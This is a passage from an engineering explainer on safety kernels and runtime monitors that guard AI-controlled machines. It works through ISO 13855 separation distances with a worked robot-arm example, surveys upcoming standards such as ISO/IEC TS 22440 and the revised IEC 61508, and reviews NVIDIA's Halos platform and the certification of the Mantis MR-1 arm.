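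ISO 26262 also requires freedom from interference, meaning that a failure in one part can't spread to another and break a safety requirement. In software, designers consider whether an untrusted program could overwrite the kernel's memory, take its processor time, or corrupt or delay its messages. Partitioning and a watchdog timer can prevent such interference, but they don't help if the kernel and the backup brake share a power supply and it fails. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault directly disables two parts. Designers who rely on two parts being independent must also rule out common causes.

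### Runtime assurance in aircraft

ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), deals directly with safety kernels. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance, in which engineers establish that a function is safe through its development process before the aircraft flies. ASTM intends the runtime assurance architecture for unassured functions and for commercial products developed without traditional aerospace standards. The practice has requirements for setting the safe boundaries and for the components that enforce them, but it doesn't specify how to build a neural network.

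*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls F3269-21 and its predecessor the first certification recommendations for runtime assurance. It describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove the properties of neural networks. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, some of whom work for Boeing, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the FAA, explain the reasoning behind the revision. An applicant still has to show that its own boundaries, monitor and recovery controller are adequate, because the FAA's involvement doesn't amount to approval of any particular aircraft.

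### How far a person moves in 10 ms

ISO 13855 determines how far a protective device must be from a dangerous machine. An example is a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when a person interrupts them. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in the 2024 edition:

S = K × T + D_DS + Z

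Here S is the separation distance and K is a person's approach speed, 2,000 mm/s for a hand or arm and 1,600 mm/s for walking. D_DS is how far a hand can reach past the device before the device reacts. Z covers additional factors such as measurement errors and weakening brakes.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) defines T as the time from the device's activation to the intended risk reduction, which here means standstill. T is longer than the end-to-end reaction time used so far, which ends when the brake begins to act.

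In the following invented example, a light curtain protects people from a robot arm.

| Part of T | Time | Distance at 1,600 mm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain reacts | 15 ms | 24 mm |
| Kernel decides to stop | 10 ms | 16 mm |
| Stop command reaches the drive | 15 ms | 24 mm |
| Arm comes to a standstill | 300 ms | 480 mm |
| Tolerance | 10 ms | 16 mm |
| Total | 350 ms | 560 mm |

Suppose D_DS is 130 mm and Z is 20 mm. The calculation starts with the speed of a hand, which gives 2,000 × 0.35 + 150 = 850 mm. Because this is more than 500 mm, the designer may use the walking speed instead, as long as the result isn't below 500 mm. The separation distance is then

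1,600 × 0.35 + 130 + 20 = 710 mm

The kernel accounts for 16 mm of the 710 mm distance, and the arm's stopping time accounts for 480 mm. If wear makes the arm take 10% longer to stop, the distance grows by 48 mm, three times the kernel's share.

The 2024 edition also covers machines that move towards a person. Suppose a mobile robot drives at 1 m/s, takes 100 ms to respond and then brakes at 2 m/s². In the 0.6 s it takes to stop, the robot travels 35 cm and a person walking towards it covers 96 cm, so they need 131 cm between them plus the supplements. A further 10 ms of delay would add 2.6 cm.

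Designers can calculate T or measure it. Pilz states that if they measure it, they use the highest of ten measurements. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, up to 26% of later stops could still take longer than that. The tolerance in T has to cover these stops and wear between inspections.

ISO 13855 excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies only to people aged 14 and over. A person running at 4 m/s would cover 1.4 m in 350 ms and reach the arm before it stopped. An assessor could confirm that the 710 mm separation distance follows the standard, but the designer would still need another safeguard if people might run there.

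### Lower demands on the AI

If the tolerable rate for the carriage breaking through the barrier is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a network without a kernel would have to send fewer than one dangerous command in 10 million hours, which no practical test could confirm. A kernel that blocks every dangerous command would let the network send one every minute, because the carriage would be in danger only if the kernel failed. The kernel therefore has to meet the 10⁻⁷ target.

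ISO 26262 formalizes this trade. It grades requirements by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. A designer can split an ASIL D requirement between two independent parts, assigning level D to the kernel and ordinary quality management to the AI, but only if the kernel can meet the requirement alone. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) makes the same argument for a monitor that detects when an AI component has failed and triggers the safe state. The argument depends on the share of dangerous failures that the monitor detects. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a large network can be wrong, so this share is hard to establish unless the monitor checks the machine's state directly, as the carriage's kernel does.

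The saving disappears when the AI and its monitor share software. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) states that the monitor, the switch and the backup function need a higher level of assurance than the function they guard. If the AI and the monitor both use the output of a program that cleans up camera images, that program must also meet the monitor's level. If the monitor relies on the AI's own results, the designer must either raise the AI to the monitor's level or accept a monitor that is no more trustworthy than the AI.

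A badly specified check can pass the same assessment as a good one. Suppose workers often lean 30 cm over the carriage's barrier to pick up parts, but nobody mentioned this during the hazard analysis. The kernel stops the carriage 6 mm short of the barrier, as specified, and the carriage hits a worker. The timing analysis, failure rate and fault-injection report are all correct, because engineers derived every test from the same incomplete specification. Uber's action suppression also worked as designed.

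Some standards include steps that can help find hazards missing from a kernel's specification. ISO 21448 requires engineers to look for situations that a correctly working function can't handle, and ASTM F3269 has requirements for determining the safe boundaries. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* adds that runtime assurance needs a monitor specification that engineers can implement correctly. An independent assessor may also know of similar accidents or notice a hazard during a site visit, such as workers leaning over. But these steps depend on someone recognizing the missing hazard. Testing the kernel against its specification can't reveal it, so certification gives stronger assurance that a kernel meets its specification than that the specification is right.

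### Rules for AI in late 2026

*Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) notes that mature functional-safety standards don't yet deal with AI and that some forbid its use. The report distinguishes AI inside a safety function from a conventional safety function that protects people from AI-controlled equipment. A safety kernel without learned components belongs to the second group, so its designer can follow the existing standards. ISO/IEC also warns that a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. This mainly affects performance when the network is behind an independent kernel, but it undermines the certificate when the network is inside the kernel.

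TR 5469 only gives information, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers the same uses of AI, including conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the specification applies to all types of AI unless it states otherwise and includes details on machine learning. The series is still in development. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* entry for Part 3, which contains examples, lists it as a committee draft whose comment period ended on 11 April 2026. A designer can use the drafts as guidance, but their requirements may still change.

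IEC 61508 is also changing. The published edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for its replacement. The final vote on the new Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closes on 13 November 2026. The new part clarifies how AI fits into the scope, but confines the related requirements to the hazard and risk analysis and refers to outside guidance for the rest. It also introduces requirements on the independence of people who do safety assurance.

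Humanoid robots need separate rules because they can fall when the power goes off. ZDNet Korea's article on humanoid safety standards reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively keep their balance. They plan to publish it around May 2028.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Standards offer accepted ways to meet its legal requirements. If a safety component has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, an independent body designated by a national authority must take part in the assessment. The carriage's fixed inequality is outside this category, but a kernel that uses a neural network to recognise people may fall within it. The wording is open to dispute when the network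 no longer changes after training. The regulation also treats anyone who substantially modifies a machine as its manufacturer, so a factory that replaces a certified kernel with its own may have to repeat the assessment. Neither the regulation nor the standards set a general 10 ms limit.

### Two recent products

NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics is a platform on which other companies can build safety functions. Its main computer, IGX Thor, runs the AI and contains a "safety island", a separate processor with its own power, clocks, inputs and outputs, which is the kind of isolation a safety kernel needs. In one configuration, a hypervisor also separates Linux, which runs the AI, from QNX, a real-time operating system for safety-critical programs. NVIDIA offers this software in early access.

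NVIDIA describes the safety island as "SIL 3 capable". A designer can use it in a SIL 3 function, but the finished function reaches SIL 3 only if the sensors, the program on the island and the brakes also meet the requirements. For example, NVIDIA's link between sensors and computer has a SIL 2 safety protocol, so a function that depends on that link alone would normally be limited to SIL 2, whatever the level of the processor.

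The company reports the testing organisations TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland have confirmed compliance for its vehicle and robot platforms. Its description of the safety island gives a processing speed but no response time. The application note on safety use is available only under a non-disclosure agreement. Agility, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, is adding the platform to its system for detecting people.

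Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) reports that the Finnish company SGS Fimko certified the MR-1, a finished robot arm, to ISO 10218-1, for industrial robots, and ISO 13849-1. Mantis calls the MR-1 the first fenceless, high-speed industrial arm with such a certificate. It says the arm has 47 safety functions, all certified to PL d, but doesn't list them and describes only one, a system that detects nearby objects and adjusts the arm's speed.

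PL d means fewer than one dangerous hardware failure per million hours for each function. It doesn't measure how quickly a function responds, and the announcement contains no response or stopping times. These times matter more for the MR-1 than for most arms because Mantis gives its maximum speed as 10 m/s, which is 10 cm in 10 ms. A buyer needs the stopping times to calculate a separation distance, and they should be in the manual, since ISO 10218-1 requires manufacturers to supply them. Mantis attributes the arm's abilities to "Physical AI", but doesn't state whether learned software performs any of the 47 functions or only the tasks that those functions supervise.
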